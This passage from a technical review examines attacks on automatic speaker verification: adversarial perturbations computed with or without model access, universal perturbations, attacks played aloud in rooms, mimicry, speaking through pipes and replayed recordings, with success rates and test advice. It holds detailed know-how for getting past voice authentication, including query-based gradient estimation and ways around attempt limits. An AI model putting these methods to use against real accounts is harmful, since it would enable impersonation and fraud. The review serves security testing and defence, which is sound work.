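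But the "original" in each pair was also a rebuilt recording, so the test shows that the perturbation was hard to hear on top of the rebuilding, not that the result sounded like natural speech. Rebuilding alone can make speech sound unnatural. When Gong and Poellabauer rebuilt speech from MFCCs without adding a perturbation, ten listeners judged only 6% of it natural. Listeners judged all of the speech natural when Gong and Poellabauer perturbed the waveform directly. Rebuilding from 65 mel bands loses less than rebuilding from MFCCs, so Kreuk and colleagues' audio probably sounded better than that 6% suggests.

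Two further tests did put rebuilt audio into a verifier, but not the one used to compute the attack. They therefore tested transfer, which is whether an attack computed on one model works against another. Both targeted a model trained on YOHO with MFCCs.

| Model used to compute the attack | Accuracy, rebuilt clean audio | Accuracy, rebuilt attacked audio | False positives, clean | False positives, attacked |
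|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIMIT, mel bands | 81.55% | 58.93% | 12% | 46% |
| YOHO, mel bands | 81% | 62.25% | 16% | 46% |

These numbers are less dramatic than 94.63%, but they are better evidence of a practical weakness because the attack survived both the conversion to sound and a change of model. Rebuilding the audio also increased errors by itself. The YOHO model with MFCCs accepted 4.88% of impostors on original recordings and 16% on unperturbed rebuilt ones, so only the rise from 16% to 46% is due to the perturbation. Kreuk and colleagues don't report how well rebuilt audio fooled the model used to compute the perturbation, which is what a white-box tester would most want to know.

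### Does recurrence matter?

Few studies compare attacks on recurrent and non-recurrent speaker networks. The two that come closest have opposite results, and neither is a fair comparison.

Chen and colleagues attacked 14 speaker models under the same perturbation limit of 0.002, including a 12-million-weight LSTM trained with the GE2E loss. For each model, they kept the best result from FGSM and from PGD with 2 to 30 steps. The last column below shows how much the false acceptance rate rose when they used the model's own weights to perturb impostors' recordings.

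| Model | Training speech | EER before attack | Rise in false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector with PLDA | VoxCeleb | 1.05% | 98.3 points |
| x-vector with PLDA | VoxCeleb | 0.80% | 98.5 points |
| ECAPA-TDNN | VoxCeleb | 0.97% | 98.0 points |
| 34-layer residual network | VoxCeleb | 0.90% | 98.6 points |
| AudioNet, convolutional | LibriSpeech | 4.20% | 94.1 points |
| HuBERT, self-supervised | LibriLight | 9.13% | 92.3 points |
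| GE2E LSTM | TIMIT | 10.65% | 61.1 points |
| SincNet, convolutional | TIMIT | 5.00% | 38.0 points |

The LSTM's small training set explains its apparent robustness at least as well as recurrence does. The two models that resisted best were both trained on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences, and the convolutional one resisted better than the LSTM. The LSTM was also a poor verifier before the attack. It accepted about one impostor in ten, so its false acceptance rate could rise by at most about 89 percentage points.

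The gradients are consistent with these results. To first order, the damage depends on the sum of the absolute gradients, which Chen and colleagues measured on closed-set identification as 0.173 for ECAPA-TDNN, 0.026 for the LSTM and 0.007 for SincNet. The LSTM was therefore less sensitive than ECAPA-TDNN near the original recordings, but SincNet had an even smaller gradient without any recurrence to shrink it. The experiment doesn't show whether more steps or a higher limit would have closed the gap.

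Gong and Poellabauer found the opposite. They trained two networks to tell four speakers apart, a task on which random guessing would give a 75% error rate. Both networks had the same first layers, followed by an LSTM in one and more convolutions in the other. When the researchers perturbed the recordings using the convolutional network, its error rate rose from 29% to 44%. The LSTM network's rose from 31% to 62%, although the attack wasn't computed on it.

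The LSTM's error barely changed with small perturbations but rose quickly with larger ones, while the convolutional network's rose steadily. A test at a single low limit would therefore have made the LSTM look safe. However, the perturbations in this experiment were large. Each could change a sample by up to 3.2% of the full range of the audio, 32 times as much as Chen and colleagues allowed. The experiment also had only four speakers and an initial error rate near 30%, so its conditions were very different from those of a working verifier.

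The evidence shows that recurrence isn't the source of the weakness. An i-vector system has no recurrent network, yet it failed almost completely in Chen and colleagues' tests. *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems* (2019) had already shown that such systems were vulnerable. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that three different attacks seriously degraded both an x-vector system and one built on a residual network. Kamel and colleagues cite x-vector experiments in which PGD and similar methods cut accuracy to nearly zero with changes to the audio limited to only 0.001.

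The table also shows that low error rates on ordinary speech offer no protection, since the four most accurate models all failed almost completely. A more accurate verifier therefore wouldn't necessarily have resisted the attack better in Kreuk and colleagues' experiment, which answers one doubt about their result.

A fair test of recurrence would take relatively little work. Researchers would train an LSTM and a convolutional encoder on the same recordings with the same loss until their EERs were similar. They would then perturb the waveform, adding PGD steps until the attack's success rate stopped rising, and repeat this over a range of perturbation limits. They have had little reason to do so since the field moved away from recurrent encoders. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) uses PGD with a limit of 0.01 and up to 20 steps against four models: ECAPA-TDNN, an x-vector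 network, a residual network and RawNet. Some versions of RawNet contain a GRU, but the experiment wasn't designed to isolate its effect.

### One perturbation for many sentences

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each recording. A *universal perturbation* is a single $\delta$ that works on many. The attacker computes it by raising the average loss over a set of recordings $x_1,\dots,x_N$:

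$$\max_\delta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell(x_n+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (2020) showed that universal perturbations exist for speaker recognition. They threaten systems that ask the caller to read a new text each time. An attacker can't compute a perturbation for a sentence without knowing it, but can prepare a universal one in advance. Such systems often check the words too, so the perturbation must not spoil the speech recogniser's transcript. *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021) presented one that targets a chosen speaker, works with any text and has little effect on speech recognition.

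A fixed secret phrase poses a different problem for the attacker, who may never have heard the victim say it. Sankala, Parvathala and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Text-dependent Speaker Verification System*, tested whether an attacker could use other recordings of the victim instead. Their verifier used WavLM and was trained to recognise 16,200 combinations of 1,620 speakers and ten phrases, so its embeddings represented both the voice and the words. They tested it on 62 other speakers, each with ten phrases.

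The attack takes recordings $u_1,\dots,u_M$ of the victim saying other phrases, plus a sentence $s$ to be altered, and looks for a perturbation $v$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max\big(\tau - S(u_i,\,s+v),\,-k\big)$$

where $S$ is the similarity score, $\tau$ the threshold and $k$ the margin by which the score should clear it. The altered sentence ends up close to all of the victim's known recordings. The hope is that it also ends up close to the one phrase the attacker has never heard the victim say.

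| Sentence altered | Attack success rate | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The victim saying a wrong phrase | 64.28% | 30.30 dB |
| An impostor saying the right phrase | 60.52% | 35.01 dB |
| An impostor saying a wrong phrase | 42.12% | 32.37 dB |

Without perturbation, the verifier's EER was 2.22%, 0.46% and 0.18% for these three kinds of sentence, so the perturbation caused nearly all the successes. The attack in the last row worked four times in ten, even though the perturbation had to supply both the voice and the phrase.

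Sankala and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each combination of victim, phrase and attacker's sentence, so it was not quite universal, as Kamel and colleagues describe it. Each perturbation had to work against several repetitions of the phrase that were not used to compute it, so the attack generalised across enrolment recordings rather than across attackers' sentences.

Sankala and colleagues also object that most white-box attacks on text-independent verifiers assume the attacker has the victim's enrolment recording, which the attacker could just play to the system. This is a good objection to the attacks as a model of real crime, but a weaker one to their use as tests. A tester perturbs a recording to find out how easily the score moves, and doesn't need the attack to be the easiest one available to a criminal. A perturbation also lets the attacker speak new words, which replaying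 a recording does not. The same objection applies in part to their own scenario, since someone with several recordings of the victim could try cloning the voice and having it say the phrase.

### Which sounds and phrases are easier to attack

Sankala and colleagues found that some of the ten phrases were clearly harder to attack than others. "Okay Google" was among the hardest, and "Birthday parties have cupcakes and ice cream" was among the easiest. They didn't establish why, but suggested looking at the speech sounds in each phrase.

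In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied speech sounds more directly, but with an attack on a speech recogniser. They perturbed recordings of 109 people so that the recogniser DeepSpeech would transcribe each recording as one of 16 target texts, then measured how far this also moved the speaker embedding. For each text, they set a threshold that 0.1% of comparisons between different people would pass, and counted how many altered recordings still matched the same person's original.

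| Text the recogniser was made to output | Still matched, ECAPA-TDNN | Still matched, residual network |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 100% | 100% |
| "open the door" | 100% | 100% |
| "shhh she sees the sea fish" | 99.1% | 100% |
| "call emergency services" | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| A 19-word sentence with many consonant clusters | 44.4% | 71.6% |

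Dar and colleagues conclude that hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh" make the speaker's identity unstable, and that length makes it worse. Their figures support the claim about length much better than the one about hissing sounds. The sentence about the sea fish consists largely of hissing sounds, yet nearly every recording still matched. Longer target texts also needed stronger perturbations. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from around 40 decibels in the quietest cases, where the speech had 10,000 times the perturbation's power, to around 15 in the loudest, where it had about 30 times. The extra noise alone could account for much of the drift.

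The texts in the table are what the attacker wanted the recogniser to output, not what the people said, so a builder can't use the results to choose a passphrase. Each altered recording was compared with its own original, so the match rates are probably higher than they would be against a voiceprint enrolled on another day.

Sankala and colleagues' phrases are better evidence on that choice, because people spoke them. The phrase hardest to attack was short and the easiest was long. That would fit the accumulation effect, since a longer recording gives an attacker more values to change, but two phrases out of ten can't establish it. If it holds, builders face a tradeoff, because longer phrases also give the verifier more of the voice and usually lower its ordinary error rate. A builder choosing a phrase should therefore measure each candidate's EER and attack success rate.

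## Testing when the attacker cannot see the model or must play the sound aloud

White-box tests give the attacker the network's weights and a way to submit an audio file directly, both of which someone attacking a real product usually lacks. A bank keeps its weights secret, so an outsider cannot use them to compute gradients. A smart speaker takes in sound only through its microphone, so a perturbation must still work after being played through a loudspeaker and across a room. Researchers have overcome each obstacle, and sometimes both at once, but their success rates range from 0% to 100% depending on the test setup.

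### Scores in place of gradients

A service that returns a similarity score with each answer gives away a good deal. Suppose an impostor's recording scores 0.410 against Ana's voiceprint. The attacker adds a faint random noise and gets 0.413, then subtracts the same noise and gets 0.407. That noise evidently points uphill. The attacker repeats this with other random noises $u_1,\dots,u_m$ and averages them, weighting each by the score it produced:

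$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S(x+\sigma u_j)\,u_j$$

Here $S$ is the score and $\sigma$ sets how loud the noise is. On average the result is close to the gradient, and the attacker can use it for the same small, clipped steps as in PGD.

The gradient estimate is poor because a four-second recording has 64,000 values, and a few dozen queries measure the slope along only a few dozen directions. By a rough calculation, a step along such an estimate gains about 2% of what a step along the true gradient would. Weak steps still add up, so an attacker without access to the model can compensate by making more queries.

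FAKEBOB, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Who is Real Bob?*, works this way. It also has to estimate the acceptance threshold, which services don't disclose. The attack gradually raises the score of a rejected recording until the system accepts it, then uses that score, which is just above the threshold, as its estimate. On an i-vector system with a threshold of 1.45, the estimate was 1.47.

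The attacks targeted three open-source systems with five enrolled speakers. The goal was about 100 altered recordings per task, each meant to pass as one chosen person. No sample could change by more than 0.002, the same limit as in the white-box tests of AS2T. The results for two of the systems are below.

| System | Task | Attack success rate | Average queries per recording | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
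| i-vector | Verification | 99% | 4,200 | 34 minutes |
| i-vector | Closed-set identification | 99% | 6,200 | 47 minutes |
| i-vector | Open-set identification | 99% | 4,300 | 38 minutes |
| x-vector | Verification | 100% | 4,600 | 12 minutes |
| x-vector | Closed-set identification | 100% | 5,850 | 10 minutes |
| x-vector | Open-set identification | 100% | 4,750 | 17 minutes |

Closed-set identification took the most queries, although its decision rule has no threshold. This is probably because the voices in that test belonged to enrolled people, so the attack had to beat each speaker's own high score. The attack was also harder when the speaker and the target were of different sexes. On the i-vector open-set system, it averaged 7,000 queries for these pairs and 1,600 for pairs of the same sex.

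These systems had lax thresholds that let in about 10% of ordinary impostors. When Chen and colleagues tightened the i-vector system's threshold to the equal-error point (2.2%), the attack still succeeded 99% of the time but needed about 45% more queries.

The result also held on TalentedSoft, a commercial Chinese service that returned scores and had false acceptance and false rejection rates of only 0.15% on ordinary speech. FAKEBOB got 20 strangers accepted as each of five enrolled people, a 100% success rate, with about 2,500 queries per recording.

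The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) describes the minutes of computing needed for each recording as a limit on real-world use. That seems right when the system requires a new sentence each time and an answer within seconds. When any sentence will do, the attacker can prepare the recording in advance, and the number of queries matters more than the time.

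### Hiding the scores, limiting the attempts

Microsoft's Azure service returned a decision and one of three confidence levels but no scores, so FAKEBOB could not estimate a gradient. Chen and colleagues instead generated adversarial recordings on their own system and tried them on Azure. On open-set identification with five enrolled speakers, 26% passed as the chosen person and 41% as anyone enrolled. Those recordings were noisy, with speech less than five times as powerful as the perturbation. Doubling the limit on the perturbation raised the rates to 34% and 57%, but the speech then had only 1.7 times the perturbation's power.

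Azure's text-dependent verifier resisted the attack much better. It rejected 190 of 200 recordings with an error message because they were too noisy, and accepted one of the other ten. The paper reports this as a 10% success rate, though the attacker succeeded only once in 200 tries. Most of this protection came from a simple noise check, which may also reject genuine users who call from a noisy street.

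An attacker who can't see the system's scores can still search by querying it, using only its accept and reject decisions, though this takes longer. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists one such attack, Occam, as needing about 10,000 queries per recording and succeeding 100% of the time when the attacker submits files to commercial services.

Limits on attempts hurt these methods more. Jingdong, another Chinese service, allowed 500 queries a day, so FAKEBOB's 2,500 would take five days. On a smart speaker, every query has to be played aloud. At three and a half seconds each, 2,500 queries would mean playing strange sounds in someone's home for nearly two and a half hours. An attacker can spread queries out to stay under a daily limit, as Chen and colleagues point out for FAKEBOB. That doesn't work if the voiceprint locks after a handful of failures, no matter who made them or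 how slowly. However, such a lock lets anyone shut the owner out by failing on purpose.

For a black-box test to be fair, researchers should therefore report what the service returned, how many queries each success took, and how many of those queries the service would have refused. For example, a 99% success rate after 4,000 queries that each returned a score is weak evidence that the attack would work on an account that locks after three tries.

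### Practising on substitute models

The attacker can avoid queries by building a *substitute*, their own speaker recognition system. They enrol the victim in it using recordings from sources such as public videos, compute the perturbation using the substitute's exact gradients, and submit only the finished recording to the target. Kreuk and colleagues' rebuilt recordings transferred this way from one LSTM verifier to another, though they were less effective on the second.

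Adversarial audio made on a substitute network often fails on the target because it overfits to the substitute. Each second of a recording gives the attack 16,000 values to adjust, so the search can exploit quirks of one network that another doesn't share. In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, transfer to most target systems succeeded less than 6% of the time, even when the substitute had the same architecture, training data, features and scoring method as the target.

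QFA2SR uses remedies similar to those for overfitting in ordinary training. The attack computes one perturbation against several substitute models, so that it can't depend on the quirks of any one. It first rescales their losses, because PLDA and cosine scores are on different scales and one system would dominate a plain sum. At every step it also distorts the recording at random, with echo, noise, changes of speed and missing pieces, so that the perturbation has to work despite these distortions.

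The table shows the results on commercial services, where the attacker had recordings of the victim but not the ones used for enrolment. The ordinary attack takes repeated gradient steps on a single substitute model.

| Service | Task | Ordinary transfer attack | QFA2SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Open-set identification | 12.7% | 82.8% |
| iFlytek | Open-set identification | 15.5% | 39.5% |
| TalentedSoft | Open-set identification | 6.5% | 27.4% |
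| Azure | Text-dependent verification | 13.0% | 61.9% |
| Jingdong | Text-dependent verification | 12% | 66% |

When restricted to transfer attacks, FAKEBOB succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time on the same three open-set services. Its own paper reports 26% on Azure, but those earlier recordings had more than three times as much noise relative to the speech, and Azure may have changed between the two tests.

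Most of QFA2SR's gain came from the random distortions. On Azure, when the attacker had the actual enrolment recordings, the success rate rose from 18.9% to 27.2% with a better loss function, to 42.8% with several substitute models, and to 89.6% with the distortions. Adding the distortions to FAKEBOB cut its success rate from 17.5% to 3.8%, because FAKEBOB estimates its gradient from small differences between scores, and random distortions obscure those differences.

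Hiding scores doesn't stop QFA2SR, because it never uses them. Limiting attempts helps only a little. Chen and colleagues found that the attack got past Jingdong within four tries 96% of the time when it used the most promising recordings. TalentedSoft was the hardest service to fool, but a 27.4% chance of success per try would still give a 62% chance over three tries if the tries were independent. They probably aren't, because some victims' voiceprints are harder to match than others.

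An attacker trying to pass as one particular person gained little from knowing who else had enrolled. On open-source targets, enlarging the enrolled group from 10 people to 1,000 only slightly lowered the success rate for passing as a chosen person and raised the rate for passing as any enrolled person.

The paper calls the perturbation imperceptible, but its listening test did not ask whether people heard noise. The test asked whether two recordings came from the same speaker, and 76.7% of answers correctly said that the altered voice was not the victim's. On the open-set services, the speech had only about 12 times the power of the perturbation, compared with about 1,400 times for FAKEBOB on the open-source i-vector system. The recordings scored around 1.2 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality that runs from about 1 to 4.5. Noise would not matter on an automated phone line, but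 a human agent might well ask the caller to ring back.

### What a room does to a perturbation

Once the attacker has to play the recording, the microphone no longer receives the numbers that the attack computed. Sound reaches it directly and also by way of the walls, floor and furniture, and each reflection arrives later and weaker. Acousticians describe all these paths with a *room impulse response*, a list $h$ that gives the strength of the sound arriving after each delay. The microphone receives

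$$y_t = \sum_k h_k\,x_{t-k} + n_t$$

where $x$ is the recording and $n$ is background noise.

People can understand speech in most rooms despite reflections, but a finely tuned perturbation may stop working. At 4,000 Hz a sound wave is about 8.6 centimetres long, so a reflection that travels 4.3 centimetres further than the direct sound arrives exactly out of step and partly cancels it. Moving the microphone by the width of a hand changes which frequencies cancel. The devices also distort the sound. Small loudspeakers reproduce low notes weakly, and every loudspeaker and microphone favours some frequencies over others.

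Timing also matters, because a verifier cuts the sound into frames starting from the moment it begins to listen, and the attacker can't control that moment to the millisecond. If the perturbation is part of the recording, it at least stays aligned with the speech. If the attacker plays it from a separate loudspeaker while talking, it must work at whatever offset occurs between the two.

The usual answer is to compute the perturbation for many rooms at once. With impulse responses $h^{(1)},\dots,h^{(K)}$, measured or simulated, the attacker maximises the average loss:

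$$\max_\delta\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(h^{(k)} * (x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

where $*$ is the sum over delays in the previous formula. Suppose one change to the recording raises the score by 0.10 in one room and lowers it by 0.02 in nine others, while another change raises it by 0.03 in all ten. An attack computed for the first room alone picks the first change. Averaged over the ten rooms, the first change loses 0.008 and the second gains 0.03, so the attack picks the one that also has a good chance in an eleventh room. The price is a smaller gain in any single room, so the attacker usually needs a louder perturbation.

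### Attacks played aloud

For FAKEBOB, Chen and colleagues made the perturbation louder instead of modelling room acoustics, and pushed the score further past the threshold so that it could drop during playback and still pass. They then played the adversarial audio from a portable loudspeaker in a room of 10 by 4 metres, recorded it on a phone, and submitted the new recordings as files. At one metre, the success rate against the i-vector system was 100% in open-set identification, 80% in closed-set identification and 76% in verification. The success rate fell quickly with distance.

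| Distance | Attack success rate | Genuine speakers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 100% | 0% |
| 2 metres | 70% | 5% |
| 4 metres | 40% | 10% |
| 8 metres | 10% | 32% |

The last column, which many other experiments lack, helps explain the attack's success rates. At eight metres the system also rejected a third of genuine speakers, so the attack's 10% success rate partly reflects a microphone too far away for the system to recognise speakers reliably. Noise had a similar effect. With white noise at 60 decibels, slightly quieter than the played speech, the attack worked 57% of the time and the system rejected 30% of genuine speakers. At 75 decibels the figures were 2% and 97%. Equipment mattered less. One phone gave success rates of 89–100% with three loudspeakers, and another gave 75–80%.

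On Azure, 70% of the recordings played aloud passed as the chosen speaker. But this test used only the 26% of recordings that had already worked as files. Counting the rest as failures, about 18% of all the recordings would have succeeded.

An attack can succeed less often when played aloud than when delivered digitally, even if it accounts for echo. *Practical Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) used an estimated room impulse response to compute its attack and tested it on a public dataset of 109 speakers. The attack succeeded 98% of the time digitally and 50% over the air.

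A related attack, in *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks* (2020), uses a universal perturbation to make the system identify any enrolled speaker as one the attacker chooses. Launching it is about 100 times faster than computing a new perturbation for each recording. The attack also models echo, and it succeeded over 90% of the time with 109 English speakers. A later version, *Real-time, Robust and Adaptive Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, describes the setting as white-box. Both attacks make the system confuse enrolled speakers with one another, which is a different task from getting an unenrolled speaker past a threshold.

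AS2T had a success rate close to 100% in white-box tests on audio files. QFA2SR, by Chen and colleagues, reports a rate of 89.4–100% for AS2T when the audio was played aloud, but only on open-source systems and with the same enrolment recordings as the target. Later attacks designed for physical playback include PhyTalker, which adds its perturbation to speech as the attacker talks, and TimbreAdv, from 2025.

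QFA2SR provides the most realistic test of the group because it attacked consumer products whose models the attacker could not see, and played the sound aloud. Six volunteers enrolled on three voice assistants in a meeting room with a noisy air conditioner. The attacker had recordings of each volunteer saying other sentences but not the wake phrase, and altered recordings of other people saying it. From 1.5 metres away, the success rate was 60% on Google Assistant on a Pixel 5 phone, 46% on Siri on an iPad Pro, and 70% on Alibaba's TMall Genie speaker. Six volunteers are too few to rank the products, and the makers may have changed them since Chen and colleagues reported the weakness. But these rates, reached with no queries while the attack was computed, show that requiring physical playback does not protect a device by itself.

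### The 2025 recordings

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* provides the largest body of evidence on attacks played aloud, a dataset of about 630,000 altered recordings totalling 800 hours. Each attack was meant to make one speaker pass as another, and the voices came from 5,669 people. The researchers played the recordings through three loudspeakers costing from $50 to $300 and recorded them on three phones. They did this in a soundproof studio with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker, so the dataset mainly shows the effects of the devices and very little of the effects of rooms.

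White-box attacks always succeeded when the audio was given to the verifier as a file. To test whether attacks transferred between models, the researchers computed each perturbation on three of the four verifiers and tried it on the fourth.

| Target | White-box, file | White-box, played | Transfer from the other three, file | Transfer from the other three, played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 100% | 100% | 70.3% | 57.8% |
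| x-vector | 100% | 100% | 88.2% | 75.8% |
| Residual network | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 60.3% |
| RawNet3 | 100% | 33.5% | 88.9% | 79.5% |

Playback made no difference to the white-box attack on three of the verifiers. Against RawNet3, however, perturbations computed with full access to the model worked a third of the time after playback, while those computed without any access to it worked four times in five.

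The paper's explanation is that RawNet3 learns its own features from the raw waveform, whereas the other three use MFCCs, which depend less on the fine detail that playback destroys. An attack on RawNet3 can therefore rely on detail that is lost in the loudspeaker, while an attack on the other three has to use coarser changes that survive playback. Another possibility is that the attack stopped as soon as a recording crossed the threshold and left RawNet3 recordings with less margin than the others. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a builder who tested only white-box attacks computed on RawNet3 would have thought it fairly safe.

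The researchers then trained a network to imitate how each combination of loudspeaker and phone changes sound, and ran the attack through it. This accounts for differences between devices, much as averaging over rooms accounts for differences between rooms. The white-box success rate on RawNet3 for audio played aloud doubled from 33.5% to 66.9%. Transfer to ECAPA-TDNN rose from 57.8% to 75.8%, but transfer to RawNet3 rose only from 79.5% to 80.8%. The network imitates specific devices, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's phone would probably gain less.

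None of the four verifiers is recurrent, and the providers of the commercial services don't disclose their models. These tests therefore don't measure how well an attack played aloud transfers to an LSTM.

### Why the results disagree

Kamel and colleagues conclude that perturbations work when the attacker has full access to the model but often fail when played over the air. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with success rates of 60% and more. Some of the difference comes from speech recognition, where there is stronger evidence that attacks fail over the air. *Imperio* (2020), which covers attacks that make a recogniser output chosen words, notes that the best existing examples usually had to be fed in as files and failed when played in a room. Such an attack has to control a whole sequence of words, whereas an attack on a verifier only has to push one score over a threshold and can aim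 well above it to allow for losses.

Loudness explains much of the remaining difference between attacks tested as files and attacks played aloud. The near-perfect, nearly inaudible results come from files, while the attacks that survive playback mostly use louder perturbations. In FAKEBOB's listening test, 20% of answers reported noise in quiet recordings that had stopped working when played aloud, compared with 11% for untouched speech and 85% for recordings that still worked. Only three recordings represented that last group, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Perturbations that nobody can hear rarely survive playback, but the same is not true of those that sound like a bad phone line.

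Distance also explains part of the variation in results. The favourable results come from 0.3 to 1.5 metres, and FAKEBOB's success rate was already 30 percentage points lower at two metres. A phone on a desk is therefore a more plausible target than a smart speaker across the room. The choice of recordings matters too. In the Azure test, changing the recordings raised the success rate from 18% to 70%.

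To find out whether a particular product is vulnerable, a builder can test it with perturbations computed on substitute models and enrolment speech that the attacker never had, played to the product's own microphone in several ordinary rooms and at several distances. The results should count every recording, including those that fail even when fed to the system directly as files. The test should also play the same impostors' recordings without the perturbation, to show how many acceptances the perturbation caused, and genuine users' recordings through the same loudspeaker, to show whether the system rejected the attack or would have rejected any speech played that way. Success rates should be reported separately for perturbations that listeners notice and those they don't, because a human agent at a bank might hear the perturbation, while nobody would be there to hear it if the target were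 a smart speaker in an empty kitchen.

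## Testing against imitated, replayed and cloned voices

A verifier is designed to accept speech that resembles the enrolled voice, so an attacker who can imitate, replay or clone that voice may be accepted without knowing anything about the model. The attacker usually needs recordings of the victim instead. These attacks don't depend on a network and a human listener responding to different details of the same sound, as adversarial perturbations do.

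### Human mimicry

Human imitation is the oldest approach and needs no equipment. In *I-vectors meet imitators*, Hautamäki, Kinnunen and colleagues (2013) had one professional Finnish imitator impersonate five well-known public figures. The imitations raised an i-vector verifier's false acceptance rate only slightly, much less than replay or voice conversion usually does.

*Automatic versus human speaker verification* (2015) found a larger effect on similar systems, also with Finnish speech. Imitation raised the EER of two i-vector systems from 6.80% to 13.76% and from 4.36% to 7.38%. The EER of an older Gaussian mixture system barely changed, from 10.83% to 10.31%. As with ageing voices, the EER understates the effect at a fixed threshold. At its original threshold, the better i-vector system would still have rejected 4.36% of genuine speakers but accepted more than 7.38% of the imitations.

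Human listeners made about as many errors as the automatic systems. With one impersonator, the average listener made 8 errors in 34 trials and the systems made 6. With the other, the average listener made 7 errors in 28 trials and the systems made 7 to 9.

Professional imitators can also raise a neural verifier's error rate. In *Detection and Evaluation of human and machine generated speech in spoofing attacks* (2020), a neural system had an EER of 4.86% when the impostor trials compared different impersonators speaking naturally, and 11.42% when they compared imitations with their targets, though most imitations still failed. When one impersonator imitated two people, the system mostly judged both imitations to be the same speaker, so the performers' own voices were still recognisable.

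Amateurs do much worse. In *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification* (Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2019), an i-vector system compared the natural voices of six untrained Finnish speakers with those of 7,365 celebrities and picked the closest match for each. The volunteers then listened to that celebrity and tried to copy the voice, and an x-vector system scored the results. In general, mimicking didn't bring the scores any closer to the target's. The volunteers changed their speaking rate considerably, but their pitch and the resonances of their vocal tracts only a little. An x-vector averages over the whole recording, so a change of pace probably has little effect on it.

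Attackers gained more from choosing a victim with a similar voice than from imitating the victim. The similarity rankings carried over well from the i-vector system to the x-vector system, so an attacker can search for similar voices on their own system and then target those speakers on a verifier whose model is secret. The closest of thousands of candidates is likely to have a voice quite similar to the attacker's, for the same reason that a stranger is more likely to match someone when more people have enrolled. This only helps an attacker who doesn't need a particular person's account.

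### Speaking through a tube

Ahmed's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and elsewhere found a way to change the resonances that amateurs can't control. Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2022), in *Tubes Among Us*, had people speak through plastic pipes from a hardware store. A pipe open at both ends strengthens sound at a basic frequency and its multiples:

$$f = \frac{c}{2(L + 0.8d)}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound, $L$ the pipe's length and $d$ its diameter. A pipe 154 centimetres long and 5.2 wide resonates at about 110 Hz, and one 40.6 centimetres long and 3.45 wide at about 400 Hz. The throat and mouth shape a voice in much the same way, so the pipe acts as an extra length of vocal tract.

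A pipe has only two dimensions to adjust, which keeps the search small. A program filters a recording of the attacker's speech to simulate pipes of different sizes, submits each result to the model and keeps the dimensions that give the highest score for the chosen victim. The attacker therefore needs the model's scores but no recording of the victim.

The targets were an x-vector network and ECAPA-TDNN, neither of which is recurrent. In simulations with one pipe or two joined pipes, a speaker could pass as about 500 of the 7,205 people ECAPA-TDNN could identify, and as 137 of the 250 the x-vector network could identify. Fourteen volunteers then spoke 50 sentences through each of three real pipes. On average, 61.61% of the impersonations predicted by the simulation also succeeded in this live test.

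Twelve of the volunteers also tried to imitate some of the same celebrities without a pipe, after watching videos of them for 5 to 20 minutes. They succeeded in 14 of 225 attempts, or 6.2%, and two of them accounted for 11 of the successes. The gap between this rate and the 61.61% achieved with a pipe exaggerates the pipe's advantage, because the higher figure leaves out every combination of speaker, sentence and victim for which the simulation found no success.

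Both models did closed-set identification, so even a poor match could count as a success. The successful recordings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.34 to 0.43 with the victim's speech, depending on the pipe, compared with about 0.08 for other people's speech. Ahmed and colleagues also found that the model was less confident about speech from a pipe than about normal speech. A verifier with a strict threshold might well reject the pipe speech, but they didn't test one.

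The pipe wouldn't fool many people, since listeners judged the altered voice and the victim's to be the same speaker only 16% of the time and found 63% of the altered recordings unnatural. The more serious problem is that the sound comes from a living person, so a check for loudspeakers or synthetic speech may miss it.

### Replayed recordings

An attacker who plays a recording of the victim does not need to imitate the victim's voice. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) collects results from several older verifiers.

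| System and replayed speech | Error before replay | Error with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Set phrases, recorded digits joined together, men | 1% false acceptance | 89% false acceptance |
| The same, women | 5% false acceptance | 100% false acceptance |
| Free speech by telephone, recorded from a distance | 1% EER | Almost 70% EER |
| I-vector system, several playback devices, men | 6.9% EER | 77.4% false acceptance |
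| The same, women | 17.5% EER | 69.4% false acceptance |

An EER of almost 70% means the replayed recordings tended to score higher than the genuine speakers' new attempts. None of these systems was recurrent, but there is little reason to expect an LSTM to do better. It is trained to place all of a person's recordings close together, and a replay is another of those recordings, slightly altered by a loudspeaker and a second microphone.

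A replay attack can only use what the victim has been recorded saying. If a system always asks for the same phrase, one good recording of it is enough. If the system instead picks one of 1,000 sentences at random and checks the words as well as the voice, an attacker with recordings of 20 of those sentences has a 2% chance of having the right one.

The size of the vocabulary matters more than the number of possible prompts. A random six-digit number gives a million prompts, but they use only ten words, and an attacker who has recorded the speaker saying all ten can join them in any order. The table's most successful attack, the one on set phrases, worked this way. Using the same number at every login is weaker still. WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app, had users repeat the same eight-digit number each time.

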